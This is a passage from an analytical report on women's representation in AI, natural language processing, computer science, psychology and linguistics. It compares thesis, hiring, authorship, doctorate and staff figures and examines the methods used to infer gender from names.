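The text does not give women's share of the theses, and the gap may be the difference between the number written by men and the number written by women. If so, it could widen just because AI grew. For example, if women wrote 30 of 100 AI theses in one year and 90 of 300 some years later, men's lead would rise from 40 theses to 120 while women's share stayed at 30%. The number of AI theses rose sharply after 2015, so this growth could account for much of the result.

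The comparison within disciplines is stronger evidence. In disciplines where women and men wrote fairly similar numbers of theses overall, women wrote a much smaller share of the theses on AI. Growth in the number of AI theses cannot produce that result. However, the result conflicts with Nesta's finding that women's share of authors in biology was higher on AI papers than on papers in general. This is probably because the biology on arXiv is mostly mathematical and computational and has fewer women, whereas a thesis in biology can come from any part of the subject.

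The team concludes that there are barriers within AI research itself, and points out that women supervised only 26.6% of the AI theses. That figure means little without the share for other theses, which the text does not give. The team also warns that some theses lack subject data, that sorting them by topic was difficult, and that the gender labels may contain errors.

### Jobs in AI

Figures for AI employment cover yet another population. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that women were 26% of those hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% of those hired into other jobs. The other jobs include every occupation outside AI, such as nursing and teaching, where most workers are women, so the 24-point gap does not measure the difference between AI and the rest of computing. A comparison with software engineers would be more useful.

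Most people in these jobs probably never publish a paper. AI engineer is the most common AI role on the site, and forward deployed engineer, someone who helps customers use AI, is the third most common in job postings. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that the AI jobs also include data annotators, who label examples for training AI and are split about evenly between women and men. Women's share of the technical jobs must therefore be below 26%. It is 18% for "member of technical staff", a title that AI companies often give to their researchers and engineers.

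CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* (2026) described the 26% as covering jobs that require AI skills. That is a larger group than AI occupations, because an accountant's job, for example, may also require AI skills.

According to a list compiled by WomenTech Network, women were 34.3% of all AI professionals on LinkedIn in the United States in 2025, compared with 26% of that year's new hires in the field. The two figures would be consistent if women's share were falling, but they may also be based on different definitions of AI work. One of LinkedIn's definitions of AI talent includes anyone who shows at least two AI engineering skills, whatever their job. In a separate LinkedIn analysis of 27 countries, women's share of AI roles was about 10 percentage points below their share of other roles, less than half the American gap in hiring.

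Women were 26% of American AI hires and 27.7% of American AI authors and inventors in 2025. These are mostly different people, so the two figures should not be compared, and their similarity does not confirm either one. Nesta's figure of 11.3% for Google looks like women's share of all employees, but it covers only those who had put AI research on arXiv.

### AI compared with the rest of computer science

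A fair comparison of AI with the rest of computer science needs a study that applies the same rules to both, and few studies do. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* allows this comparison for papers, and AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an earlier edition of the Stanford survey, allows it for doctorates in the United States and Canada.

| One method for both groups | Share of women in AI | Share of women in the comparison group |
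|---|---|---|
| Authorships at 2017 conferences (Frachtenberg and Kaner) | 12% | 15% in the six other areas |
| First authors, 1990–2023 (*Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*) | 15.5% | 16.6% in all computer science |
| Last authors, 1990–2023 (same data) | 13.2% | 13.3% in all computer science |
| New doctorates, 2019 (AI Index) | 22.1% | 20.3% in all computer science |

Compared with other areas of computer science, AI has a slightly lower share of women among first authors, about the same share among last authors and a slightly higher share among new doctorates. At the 2017 conferences, AI was three percentage points behind the other areas, but without human-computer interaction and computing education it was one point ahead of the remaining four. The bands in the study of nine sub-fields are too broad to separate AI from most of the others, and AI falls in the same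 10% to 20% band as theory, security and computer architecture.

Nesta's statistical model gives more support to the view that women are less well represented in AI research. With country, year and research area held constant, AI papers in machine learning and informatics were significantly less likely to have a woman among their authors. But the model measures only whether a paper has at least one woman author and doesn't adjust for the number of authors, so differences in team size could affect the result.

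Patents show a small difference in the other direction. According to PatentsView, a site for data on American patents, women were 12.6% of inventors on AI patents in 2020, up from 10.1% in 1995 and slightly above their share in other technologies. That comparison covers all patents outside AI, including mechanical ones, so it doesn't show how AI compares with the rest of computer science either.

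Differences of one or two points between AI and computer science are smaller than the likely error in inferring gender from names, especially as AI has many Chinese authors. The doctorate figures avoid that problem because university departments report their graduates' gender, but a 1.8-point difference in one year's graduates could easily be chance. AI's share of women is therefore close to the average for computer science and far below the share in psychology. The Scopus counts of 25% to 27% are consistent with this because they include many authors who work in medicine, biology and other fields that use AI.

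## Natural language processing, between computer science and linguistics

Natural language processing (NLP) is a useful test case because its researchers draw on computer science, linguistics and psychology, which have very different shares of women. Its publication record is also unusually open, since the field's main learned society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), keeps a free archive of papers from its own conferences and many others. This archive, the ACL Anthology, goes back to 1965. Several teams have estimated the share of women among authors in all or part of it. Their results differ by several percentage points, which shows how much the method affects the estimate even within one field.

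### A first count, mostly by hand

Vogel and Jurafsky (2012), in *He Said, She Said*, identified the gender of 94% of the 12,692 people who published in the Anthology from 1965 to 2008. They used name lists only for unambiguous names, because a name's usual gender can be misleading. American lists give Jan as a woman's name, but every Jan in the Anthology was a man. Among Chinese authors, Weiwei Sun is a woman and Weiwei Ding is a man. They identified about 1,100 people from personal knowledge or photographs, and colleagues in China, Taiwan and Singapore helped with Chinese names. After they looked up the last 2,048 names on a baby-name website, 761 authors remained unclassified.

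Of the authors whose gender is known, 3,359 (28.2%) were women. Vogel and Jurafsky report 26.5% because they include authors whose gender is unknown in the total. Women were first authors on 27% of the papers.

Of the 15,160 papers, 6,772, or about 45%, had at least one woman author. A table in the paper gives 33%, but that figure, like the 40.4% from Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues' data, is a share of a total that counts mixed papers twice.

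Women's share of each year's authors in the ACL Anthology rose from 13% in 1980 to 27% in 2007. The straight line that Vogel and Jurafsky fitted to the yearly figures rises less, from 19.4% to 29.1%, which they describe as a 50% increase. The Stanford NLP Group's download page for the gender labels, *Gender in the ACL Anthology*, describes the change as an approximate doubling. The doubling depends on the figure for 1980, a year with few papers, so the fitted line is more reliable.

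Vogel and Jurafsky also compared NLP with computer science. In 2007 women were first author on 27% of NLP papers and earned 20.5% of computer science doctorates in the Computing Research Association's survey. In 2002 the figures were 26% and 18%. The comparison suggests a difference but does not measure it, because it sets papers from many countries against North American degrees, as they partly acknowledge.

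In NLP, counting people and counting authorships should give similar estimates of the gender gap for any one year, because women published 1.07 papers per active year and men 1.03. Men wrote more papers in total because they had been in the field longer.

### Mohammad's 44,894 papers

Mohammad extended the count to June 2019, with 44,894 papers by 37,733 people, and relied much more on names to infer gender. The labels came from Vogel and Jurafsky's list of 11,932 authors, American birth records, and a list of 9.3 million PubMed authors with their genders. From the last two, Mohammad kept only first names that belonged to one gender at least 95% of the time.

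| What Mohammad counted | Classified | Share of women among those classified |
|---|---|---|
| Authors (people) | 28,682 (76%) | 29.7% |
| First authors of papers | 37,297 (83%) | 29.2% |
| Last authors of papers | 39,368 (88%) | 25.5% |

Mohammad tested the name lists on the authors whom Vogel and Jurafsky had labelled. Precision, the proportion of the lists' labels that were right, was 98.4% for the birth records and 98.3% for PubMed. This test is easier than the real task, because Vogel and Jurafsky's labels stop in 2008 and come partly from American census names. It therefore gives little evidence of how well an American list works for authors who entered the field later.

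The lists also missed many people. The birth-record list gave the right gender for 69.8% of the test authors, and the PubMed list for 81.4%. In the full archive, 24% of authors have no gender label. Women would be 25% of all authors if they made up 10% of this unlabeled group, and 32% if they made up 40%.

*The State of NLP Literature* (Mohammad, 2019), an earlier version of the study, inferred gender from birth records alone, with a threshold of 99%, and could classify the first authors on 26,637 papers. Women were 30.3% of them. The 2020 version classified the first authors on 10,660 more papers, and women's share fell to 29.2%. If the earlier labels did not change, women were about 26% of the first authors on the added papers. If they were also 26% of the first authors still unclassified, the overall figure would be 28.7%, half a point below the published one. But the remaining names are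 the hardest to classify, many of them Chinese, and the share of women among these authors may be different.

Women's share stops rising in both versions, but at different times. In the 2019 version it peaks at 32.9% in 1999 and falls slightly in the last few years of the data. In the 2020 version it rises until the mid-2000s and then stays level, at about 28% of authors and 29% of first authors in 2018. Vogel and Jurafsky saw a continuous rise because their data end at about the time it stopped. Their trend line, if extended to 2018, would have reached 32.5%. In slides for a talk on the 2020 paper, Mohammad compared NLP with the whole of arXiv, where women's share was lower but had kept rising through the 2010s.

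### Conferences, topics and experience

Women's share of first authors varies by publication venue. Mohammad found a share of 21% to 24% at the conferences EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), CoNLL and IJCNLP, and among papers that demonstrate software. The share was 24% to 28% in journals and at the other leading conferences, and 31.7% at workshops. It was highest, 33% to 36%, at the conferences LREC and RANLP and at a specialist conference on semantics.

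LREC, the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, strongly affects the total because it is the largest source of NLP conference papers. It accepts about 60% of submissions, and much of its work concerns collections of text and speech. Women's higher share there could come from the subject or from the higher acceptance rate, and the counts can't be used to tell these effects apart.

Women and men also differ in the topics they write about. Vogel and Jurafsky used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear in the same papers, and kept 73 topics. The topics women wrote about most relative to men were speech acts (what speakers do by saying something), prosody (rhythm and intonation), sentiment, dialogue, the grammar of verbs, summarisation, working out what pronouns refer to, and tutoring systems. Men wrote relatively more about parsing (finding the grammatical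 structure of sentences), probability theory, efficient algorithms and formal semantics, which represents meaning in logic.

Mohammad used a simpler method based on pairs of words in paper titles and found much the same pattern in data that extend eleven years further. Women's share of first authors was high for "spoken dialogue", "document summarization" and "language resources", and low for "dependency parsing", "language models" and "neural models". It was also high for papers on Russian, Portuguese, French and Italian. Across the 66 most common pairs, women's share did not correlate significantly with the number of papers, so women were not simply concentrated in small topics.

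Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, found a sharper contrast among well-established researchers. Tint searched the Anthology for 15 keywords, took the top 50 authors for each, and inferred their gender from pronouns on web pages about them. Women made up an average of 34% of the top authors for the three keywords on fairness, bias and ethics, and 18% for the other twelve, which included language models and machine translation. The two groups had 150 and 600 people, so the 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Tint argues that the field's recent gains in diversity are concentrated in fairness research, but data from a single point in time cannot show where gains occurred. The search also favours prolific authors, who are usually less likely to be women.

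Women's share of first-author papers varies less with experience. In Mohammad's data, women wrote 30% of the first-author papers by people in their first year of publishing in the Anthology and 27.4% of those by people in their sixth. The share recovered to 29.4% by the eighth year before falling again. The early decline is statistically significant, and Mohammad suggests that graduate school may harm women's productivity more than men's. The decline could also mean that women leave at a higher rate than men, or that beginners publish in workshops and later move to the leading conferences, where women's share is lower. A linguist with ten years of publications elsewhere counts as a beginner on this measure.

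### Why another count gives 23%

*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* covers 15,337 papers from three leading conferences: the main annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), its North American counterpart (NAACL), and EMNLP. Women were 23.2% of first authors and 21.7% of last authors, and held 22.2% of authorships.

The 2026 paper's 23.2% and Mohammad's 29.2% come from counts that differ mainly in which papers they include and how they treat unclassified names. The lower figure is not evidence of a decline over time, because the 2026 paper covers papers published between 1979 and 2021, most of which are also in Mohammad's data.

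In Mohammad's data, women were 21% to 24% of first authors at EMNLP, which supplied 35% of the papers in the later study, and 24% to 28% at ACL and NAACL, which supplied the rest. With those weights, Mohammad's method would have given 23.0% to 26.6% for the three conferences combined. The choice of conferences therefore explains at least 2.6 points of the six-point difference, about 4.4 if the middle of that range is right, and possibly all of it.

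Unclassified names cannot explain the whole difference. Mohammad could not classify 17% of first authors, and even if all of them were men, women's share would fall only to 24.3%. Unclassified names could explain the difference that remains after accounting for the choice of conferences. If 24.8% of the classified first authors at the three conferences were women (the middle of the range), and 17% of all first authors were again unclassified, women would need to be about 15% of the unclassified authors to produce an overall share of 23.2%. That is possible, but nobody has checked it.

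The 2026 team labelled every author's gender, using name lists for 77% of the 17,122 different first names, the services Genderize and Genni for another 10%, and web searches for the remaining 13%. When the team tested Genderize on Vogel and Jurafsky's authors, 98.1% of its labels for men were right but only 88.8% of its labels for women. These errors inflate women's share, so they cannot explain why the team's figure is lower than Mohammad's. The web searches are harder to assess because the team reports its labels per first name. If everyone with the same name received the same gender, either Weiwei Sun or Weiwei Ding was mislabelled.

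Attendance figures also put women at about a quarter of the main conference. In its diversity statistics for 2017, the ACL counted 429 women (24%), 1,235 men (70%) and 103 people (6%) of other or unknown gender. Without the last group, women were 25.8%. Tint and others quote the 24% as a share of members, but the ACL had no full membership data and instead used the people who attended that year's conference in Vancouver. It planned to publish figures for all members from 2018, but Tint found no public report newer than the one for 2017. The ACL's page also lists 14 women among the 46 ACL Fellows (30%), though each person changes that share by about two points.

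### The comparison with library science, and the question of citations

The 2026 team also applied its method to 21,900 papers published from 1990 to 2021 in 14 library and information science journals. Women were 37.4% of first authors and 34.5% of last authors, about 14 and 13 percentage points more than in NLP.

The gap between the fields is probably real, but its size depends on which NLP papers are compared. With Mohammad's figure for the whole Anthology, the gap in first authors shrinks from 14 points to eight, and with LREC or RANLP alone it almost disappears. Missing names were also handled differently in the two fields' data. The team left out 2,057 library science papers on which it could not identify every author, often because the journal printed only initials.

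The 2026 study mainly aimed to find which teams receive the most citations. Mohammad had found that NLP papers with a woman as first author averaged 37.6 citations and those with a man 50.4, with medians of 11 and 13. The average was higher for male first authors in 54 of the 66 topics, so the choice of topic is unlikely to explain the gap. The 2026 study concluded that citations peak when one gender makes up 5% to 15% of a paper's authors, and that the peak for NLP is at about 10%.

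That conclusion is weak. A team can have 10% women only if it has about ten members, and most NLP papers have two to four authors. The study used an index of gender balance that is 0 when all authors have the same gender and 0.5 when women and men are equal in number. Single-gender teams wrote 47.4% of the multi-author NLP papers, and the median index was 0.278, the value for one woman among six authors. At most 2.6% of the papers can therefore have a mixed team with an index below the median, and the whole range reported as best is below it. The citation peak depends on these few papers with large teams and on the shape of the curve that the researchers chose to fit. It may also partly reflect the citations that very large teams attract, since the analysis controls for team size only by separating teams of six or more from smaller ones.

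### As machine learning grew

In the 2010s, neural networks replaced many older methods in NLP and brought in researchers from machine learning. Women are a smaller share of authors in machine learning than in NLP, so one might expect their share of NLP authors to have fallen.

The available counts show no such fall. Mohammad's figures stay level from 2006 to 2018. Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues (2022, *NLP4NLP+5*) counted authors in 34 conferences and journals on speech and language, and found that women's share of authorships rose from 17% in 2015 to 20% in 2020. The number of people publishing each year doubled over that period, from 6,562 to 13,299, and 43% of the authors in 2020 had never published in any of the 34 venues before.

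The rise is uncertain because Mariani and colleagues could not determine the gender of 36% of the authors and assumed that women were as common in this group as among the rest. Their estimate of women's share is lower than Mohammad's, partly because they count authorships and include speech engineering. In 2020, women's share was 10% in an engineering journal on audio and speech and 13% in the speech papers at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. It was between 30% and 41% at LREC, in LREC's associated journal, and in the French conferences and journals.

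In the 2019 version of Mohammad's work, women made up a low share of first authors on papers with "neural" in their titles, and such papers were becoming more common. Women's overall share did not fall, so their share must have risen in other topics, or neural papers must have replaced some work on older subjects with few women, such as parsing.

These counts of papers end in 2021 or earlier, so they miss the growth that followed the release of ChatGPT. Newer counts will have more trouble inferring gender from names. Mohammad already found that the proportion of unclassified authors was rising, and according to a forum post by JoanneJ (2025), 51.0% of the authors at ACL 2025 were from China and 18.6% from the United States. A list of American names could leave perhaps half the authors at such a conference unclassified.

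### What a middle position can show

The best evidence that NLP has more women than neighbouring fields of computer science comes from *Voices of Her*, which applied Mohammad's method of inferring gender from names to all of AI. It covers only researchers with at least 100 citations, about half of whom had names that could be classified.

| Field | Share of women among researchers | Among first authors | Among last authors |
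|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 24.9% | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Machine learning | 17.1% | 21.2% | 16.3% |
| Computer vision | 15.6% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| All AI researchers in the data | 18.0% | 21.7% | 16.9% |

Among researchers, the share of women is about eight percentage points higher in NLP than in machine learning, and among first and last authors it is six or seven points higher. Part of the difference could come from names whose gender the method cannot infer, but both fields have many Chinese authors, so this problem should affect them similarly.

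The figure alone cannot show whether NLP has more women because it is part linguistics. Suppose women were 20% of computer scientists and 60% of linguists. A field with three quarters of its people from computer science and the rest from linguistics would be 30% women, close to Mohammad's figure. But any share between 20% and 60% would match some mixture of the two, so the explanation would fit almost any result. Testing it would require data on what the authors had studied, which none of these counts included.

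The topics only partly fit the explanation. Women write relatively more about discourse and prosody, which come from linguistics, but men write relatively more about formal semantics and theories of grammar, which come from linguistics and logic. Women are also overrepresented in work on tutoring systems and summarisation, which are applied computing. The division seems to be at least as much between formal work and work on how people use language as between linguistics and computer science.

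Women's share is high at the French conferences and in papers on several European languages, and LREC and RANLP are also European. Some of the apparent influence of linguistics may therefore come from countries where more women enter computing.

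## Psychology and linguistics, where women are often the majority

Mohammad compares NLP with psychology and linguistics, relying on Willyard's 2011 article and the Linguistic Society of America's 2017 report for the claim that participation in those two fields is "either close to parity or tilted in favor of women". Willyard counted doctorates and jobs, and the society's annual reports count students, degrees, members and staff. A reader could easily take "participation" to mean authorship, though, because the claim immediately follows a list of studies that counted authors.

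### Degrees and jobs in psychology

Willyard, in *Men*, wrote about the shortage of men on American psychology courses. Most of the figures came from the American Psychological Association.

| Group of American psychologists | Share of women |
|---|---|
| New doctorates | 76% |
| Early-career psychologists | 74% |
| The whole psychology workforce | 53% |
| Staff of graduate psychology departments | 45% |
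| Staff with tenure (a permanent post), 2009 | 39% |

Women are a majority in the first three rows, but many of the people counted there are therapists who never publish. Most of the papers are probably written by university staff, among whom men outnumbered women.

Part of the contrast comes from age. Men earned nearly 70% of American psychology PhDs in 1975 and less than 30% in 2008, so many professors working in 2009 had trained when most students were men. Jessica Kohout, who directed the association's workforce research, told Willyard that men had filled many permanent posts years earlier and still held them.

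In the newest figures for the workforce, the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, found that men were 20% of the American psychology workforce in 2023, which makes women 80%, compared with Willyard's 53%. The two figures probably cover different people, so some of the rise may come from including people with master's degrees. The institute counted everyone in the profession with at least a master's degree, while the American Psychological Association reserves the term "professional psychologist" for people with a doctoral or professional degree.

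### Who starts publishing in psychology, and who stops

The best recent source on the gender of researchers who publish in psychology is *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (Zhao, Thoma and colleagues, 2025). Women made up 62.2% of its final sample, or 48,611 of 78,216 researchers. The sample was drawn from Scopus and includes people who published their first paper between 2000 and 2014, published more than one paper, and placed at least 60% of their papers in psychology journals during their first three years. Gender was inferred with Genderize at a 70% threshold, and only 6% of the researchers had no label.

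This is almost twice the 33% in Huang and colleagues' count of older, finished careers. Women's share of these entrants ranged from 58% in applied psychology to nearly 75% in developmental and educational psychology.

Zhao and colleagues then followed these people until July 2024. They counted researchers as having left if they published nothing for five years, and dated the departure to the last paper. Anyone who had published since 2018 counted as possibly still active.

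More than half of the women had stopped publishing 15 years after their first paper, compared with 19 years for men. Both groups left fastest between the fourth and sixth years, around the time when many researchers finish a doctorate or a first temporary post. In each of those years, women's chance of continuing was about 1.5 percentage points lower than men's, and this gap was the same for people who started in 2000–2004, 2005–2009 and 2010–2014. The gap narrowed later in careers, and among those who started earliest, women who lasted more than 16 years were more likely than men to continue.

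The number of first-author papers a researcher had written was the best predictor of staying. Men had slightly more of them, and the gap peaked in the seventh year at about one extra paper for every ten men. Women tended to work at more prestigious universities and, early on, with slightly more influential co-authors, but these advantages had little effect on who stayed.

Using a statistical model, Zhao and colleagues found that women were more likely to leave than men with equal publication records, co-authors and universities. Among those who started in 2000–2004, the predicted risk in the third year was over 20% for women and 15% for men, and the gap had closed by the fifteenth year. Among those who started in 2010–2014, the gap stayed at about three percentage points through the ninth year. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to barriers not captured in publication data, such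 as unequal childcare and bias in hiring.

That interpretation is plausible, but the data show only who stopped publishing. A clinical psychologist who finishes a doctorate and begins treating patients counts as having left academia, just like someone who failed to find a university post. If women more often choose clinical practice, some of the gap reflects a choice between two careers in psychology. Lynn Bufka of the American Psychological Association told Willyard that the flexible hours of clinical work attract many women. The model adjusts for a person's branch of psychology, which partly addresses this problem, but people in the same branch can still have different plans.

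Surname changes can also distort the figures. If a woman marries and publishes under a new name, Scopus may record one woman leaving and another entering, which raises women's share of entrants and their apparent rate of departure. Zhao and colleagues searched for such cases and merged 554 pairs of records. They probably missed some, because they looked only for pairs with the same first name and either the same surname initial or a shared co-author.

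Even taken at face value, losses of this size reduce women's share only slightly. Women were 62.2% of those who started, and about half of them were still publishing after 15 years. If 60% of the men were too (a generous guess, since half of them had stopped by year 19), women would still be 58% of those who remained. Zhao and colleagues put women at only about a third of full professors in psychology, so most of that shortfall must come from something else, such as older generations with fewer women, or slower promotion.

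### Leading journals and the branches of psychology

Odic and Wojcik (2019), in *The Publication Gender Gap in Psychology*, used PubMed data from 2003 to 2018 to count authorships in 125 psychology journals with high impact factors (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles). They inferred gender from American and British name records and dropped the 12% of authorships whose names were missing from the records or common to both genders. That left 764,226 authorships on about 200,000 papers.

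Women had 44.2% of these authorships. They were 50.4% of first authors, 36.1% of last authors and 29.7% of authors who published alone.

Much of the difference between the 44.2% and Zhao and colleagues' 62.2% comes from counting authorships instead of people. In Odic and Wojcik's data, the average man had 3.56 papers and the average woman 2.44. At those averages, women would have to be about 54% of the people to have 44.2% of the authorships, so they were probably a majority of those who published in psychology's leading journals.

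The 54% may be slightly too high, because Odic and Wojcik treated each full name as a different person, so a woman who changed her surname counts as two women with fewer papers each. The difference from 62.2% is unsurprising, since their data include researchers who began long before 2000.

Men had 46% more papers per person than women overall, and 22% more after Odic and Wojcik adjusted for seniority, using the year in which each author first appeared in the data. Employment at leading universities did not explain the remaining gap. Women did not have more co-authors than men, which is evidence against the idea that they publish less because they share their work among larger teams.

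Women's share varies between branches of psychology almost as much as it does between the sub-fields of computer science.

| Type of journal | All authorships | First authors | Last authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 59.5% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Health | 52.2% | 60.3% | 45.2% |
| Clinical | 48.9% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Social and personality | 42.7% | 46.2% | 37.1% |
| Cognitive | 42.2% | 47.3% | 34.5% |
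| General, all branches | 41.8% | 45.0% | 34.2% |
| Applied and mathematical | 37.5% | 37.8% | 31.7% |
| Neuroscience | 36.5% | 45.7% | 26.6% |
| Reviews of research | 30.2% | 30.7% | 25.7% |
| Sensation and perception | 29.9% | 36.5% | 23.3% |

Developmental psychology is the only branch of psychology where most last authors are women. In sensation and perception, which studies how people see, hear and feel, women have about 30% of authorships. That is about the same as their 29.7% share of NLP authors in Mohammad's count, although Mohammad counted people rather than authorships. NLP therefore has far fewer women than developmental psychology, but it is doubtful that it has far fewer than some other branches.

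The choice of journals probably lowers the overall figure. Journals with higher impact factors tended to have fewer women, though this accounted for only 6% of the variation between journals. Odic and Wojcik took all 125 journals from the 200 with the highest impact factors, which leaves out the many journals below that level. Nearly a quarter of the papers they sorted by branch came from neuroscience journals. Without those papers, women's share of authorships rises from 44% to about 46%, assuming that papers in every branch have the same number of authors.

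Women's share also rose over the period. They reached parity among first authors in about 2011, but their share of last authors grew more slowly, and in cognitive, social and personality, and applied psychology that share did not change significantly. The overall rise helps explain why the average of 44.2% is lower than Jemielniak and Wilamowski's figure of more than half for 2021.

### Degrees and jobs in linguistics

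The Linguistic Society of America, the main learned society for linguists in the United States, compiles its annual reports from federal survey data on the number of degrees, departments' descriptions of their own staff and students in the society's online directory, and counts of the society's members. The 2020 edition, *The State of Linguistics in Higher Education* (2021), also has figures for earlier years, including 2017.

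Women earned 57% of American doctorates in linguistics in 2017 (119 of 208) and 58% in 2019 (142 of 245). They earned about a quarter in the late 1960s and overtook men in the 1980s. Women were 59% of graduate students and 73% of undergraduates in the average linguistics department that reported its numbers in 2020.

The number of women with new doctorates drops from 152 in 2007 to 67 in 2009 and returns to 160 in 2011, while the number of men hardly changes. The society suggests that the financial crisis kept women from finishing, but it is hard to see why it would not have affected men too. It seems more likely that 67 is a misprint for 167, which would also fit better with the society's total of 1,246 doctorates for 2006 to 2010. The report also states that men still receive the most doctorates, which its own figures contradict.

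In autumn 2017, women were 54% of the staff of American linguistics departments, according to an American Academy of Arts and Sciences survey that about two thirds of departments answered. They were 48% of both tenured and tenure-track staff, and 70% of staff in other posts. Their overall majority therefore came entirely from these other posts, which do not lead to a permanent job and may leave less time for research.

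No later edition of that survey updates the 54%. For the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Linguistics Departments Today* (2025), which covers autumn 2023, the survey team stopped asking heads of department about their colleagues' gender because, in the team's view, nobody should assign an identity to someone else. The team asked heads only about their own gender, and 51% were women. The survey's response rate was 54%, lower than in 2017.

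The society's directory has newer staff figures, but they are unreliable because far fewer departments reported. The number fell from 102 in 2018 to 47 in 2019 and 43 in 2020, and the society warns against comparing the years. Women were 73 of the 148 full professors recorded in 2020, or 49%, compared with 44% in 2017 and 2019, but the rise may only reflect a change in which departments replied.

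Haugen, Margaris and Calvo (2024), in *A Snapshot of Academic Job Placements in Linguistics*, avoided that problem by collecting the data themselves. In early 2019 they listed the 788 tenured and tenure-track professors on the web pages of all 63 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in linguistics. They inferred each professor's gender from the pronouns on university and personal pages or, if there were none, from the name and photograph.

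Men outnumbered women among both full professors and assistant professors, the most junior rank. This is unsurprising for full professors, many of whom were hired decades ago, but more striking for assistant professors, because women had earned most new doctorates for more than twenty years.

Graduates of the top ten departments held half of the professorships whose holders had trained in the United States or Canada, and graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone held 87. Some of the 15 departments that had placed the most graduates had few women on their own staff. Women were two of the nine staff at Harvard, four of 17 at MIT and four of 15 at the University of Pennsylvania. Haugen and colleagues chose these as the most unbalanced of the 15, so they are not typical.

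The gender balance of a department's staff may also be a poor guide to that of the people it trains. The University of Pennsylvania's staff were mostly men, but women made up a larger share of its graduates since 2000 who had become professors than of new linguistics doctorates. Among MIT graduates who had become professors, 57 were men and 30 were women, but the numbers were nearly equal for those who had graduated since 2000. At Harvard, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the University of Maryland, few of the graduates who became professors were women. Haugen and colleagues suggest that specialism may play a part, because departments that focus on sound systems and grammar may differ from those that study language in society.

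### The missing count of linguistics authors

The society does not count who writes linguistics papers, so none of these figures is a share of authors. Men could have most of the authorships in a field where women earn 58% of doctorates and hold 48% of tenured posts. If women were 48% of the people who publish and each wrote a quarter fewer papers than the average man, which is roughly the gap across all fields in Scopus, they would have 41% of authorships. If they were 58% of the people who publish and wrote as many papers as men, they would have 58%.

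In *Demographics of Publication in Linguistics*, Rolfes, Tucker and Coetzee (2025) surveyed more than 900 people who had contributed to *Language*, the society's journal, between 2015 and 2024. They wanted to know whether women, who are better represented in linguistics than in many other fields, are also well represented among its authors. They asked about gender identity, employment, country and education, and planned to compare the answers with the make-up of American linguistics departments. The abstract gives no results, and even the full results would cover only one journal and the contributors who chose to answer.

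### One method for three subjects

Britain's Research Excellence Framework allows a comparison of the three subjects by one method. Universities submit a selection of their research for assessment in 34 subject units. In *Gender and the Production of Research Impact*, Wagner, Rahal and Mills (2026) matched the outputs submitted for the 2021 assessment to the publication database Dimensions, which lists their authors. They inferred gender from first names with the gender-guesser package, and used a British name list for names the package did not recognise.

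Women had 18.6% of authorships in computer science and informatics, 41.5% in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, and 55.5% in modern languages and linguistics, the highest share of all 34 units. Only physics and mathematics had lower shares than computer science.

Wagner and colleagues also counted the researchers named in "impact case studies", in which universities describe how their research has benefited people outside academia. They are the university's own staff who did the underlying research, so the count excludes co-authors at other institutions. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* adds data on first authors of journal articles.

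| Group counted in the British assessment | Computer science and informatics | Psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience | Modern languages and linguistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorships of research outputs | 18.6% | 41.5% | 55.5% |
| First authors of journal articles | 18.6% | 50.0% | — |
| Researchers named in impact case studies | 16.2% | 54.1% | 54.0% |

Women's share is much lower in computer science than in psychology by every measure, but the gap is 23 percentage points for authorships, 31 for first authors and 38 for the researchers in the case studies. The gap varies because psychology's share changes with the measure. One reason is that Wagner and colleagues used full counting, which counts each author of a paper as one. Their figures imply that outputs in the psychology unit had about three times as many authorships with a gender label as those in computer science, and about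 six times as many as those in modern languages and linguistics. Papers with long author lists, probably mostly from neuroscience and psychiatry, therefore have a large influence on psychology's 41.5%. The case studies are also biased, because women are better represented in work that benefits schools, charities and health services than in work that leads to patents.

The units do not match the fields Mohammad had in mind. If half of the psychology unit's authorships came from neuroscience and women had 36.5% of those, as in Odic and Wojcik's journals, women would have 46.6% of the rest, which would still include psychiatry. The gap between psychology itself and computer science is therefore probably wider than 23 points.

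The unit's figure is a much weaker guide to linguistics, because the unit also covers the literature, history and culture of other countries. If linguistics supplied a quarter of the unit's authorships, women's share in linguistics would be 72% or 42%, depending on whether they had 50% or 60% of the rest. Some linguists may also be in other units, such as English language and literature, where women's share was 51.6%.

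The data for modern languages and linguistics are also thinner, with about 1.3 outputs per full-time member of staff, compared with 2.3 in computer science and 2.4 in psychology. Many of the missing outputs are probably books and chapters, which are harder to match to a list of authors. If literary scholars write most of the books, linguistics has more weight in the 55.5% than in the unit as a whole, but Wagner and colleagues' figures do not show how much more.

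## Why computer science has fewer women than psychology and linguistics

In the United States, the gap between computer science and the other two fields is widest when students finish their first degrees, and much narrower among university staff and authors. The main causes must therefore act early, on what people choose to study, and explanations that start with a researcher's career can account for only a small part of the gap.

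### Where the gap opens

The table compares the three fields in the United States, from the first degree to the published paper. The degree and staff figures for computer science also include Canada, because they come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers doctorate-granting departments in both countries.

| Stage | Computer science | Psychology | Linguistics |
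|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's level | 25% of degrees, 2024–25 | Nearly 80% of degrees | 73% of students in the average department, 2020 |
| New doctorates | 24%, 2024–25 | 76%, reported in 2011 | 58%, 2019 |
| University staff | 24% of tenured and tenure-track staff, 2025 | 45% of staff in graduate departments, reported in 2011 | 48% of tenured and tenure-track staff, 2017 |
| First authors of journal articles, 2017 | 23% | 48% | 49% to 52% |

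The share of women in computer science is almost the same at every stage, while in psychology and linguistics it falls substantially. The gap between computer science and psychology is about 55 percentage points among graduates and 25 among first authors. The gap with linguistics shrinks from 48 points to between 26 and 29.

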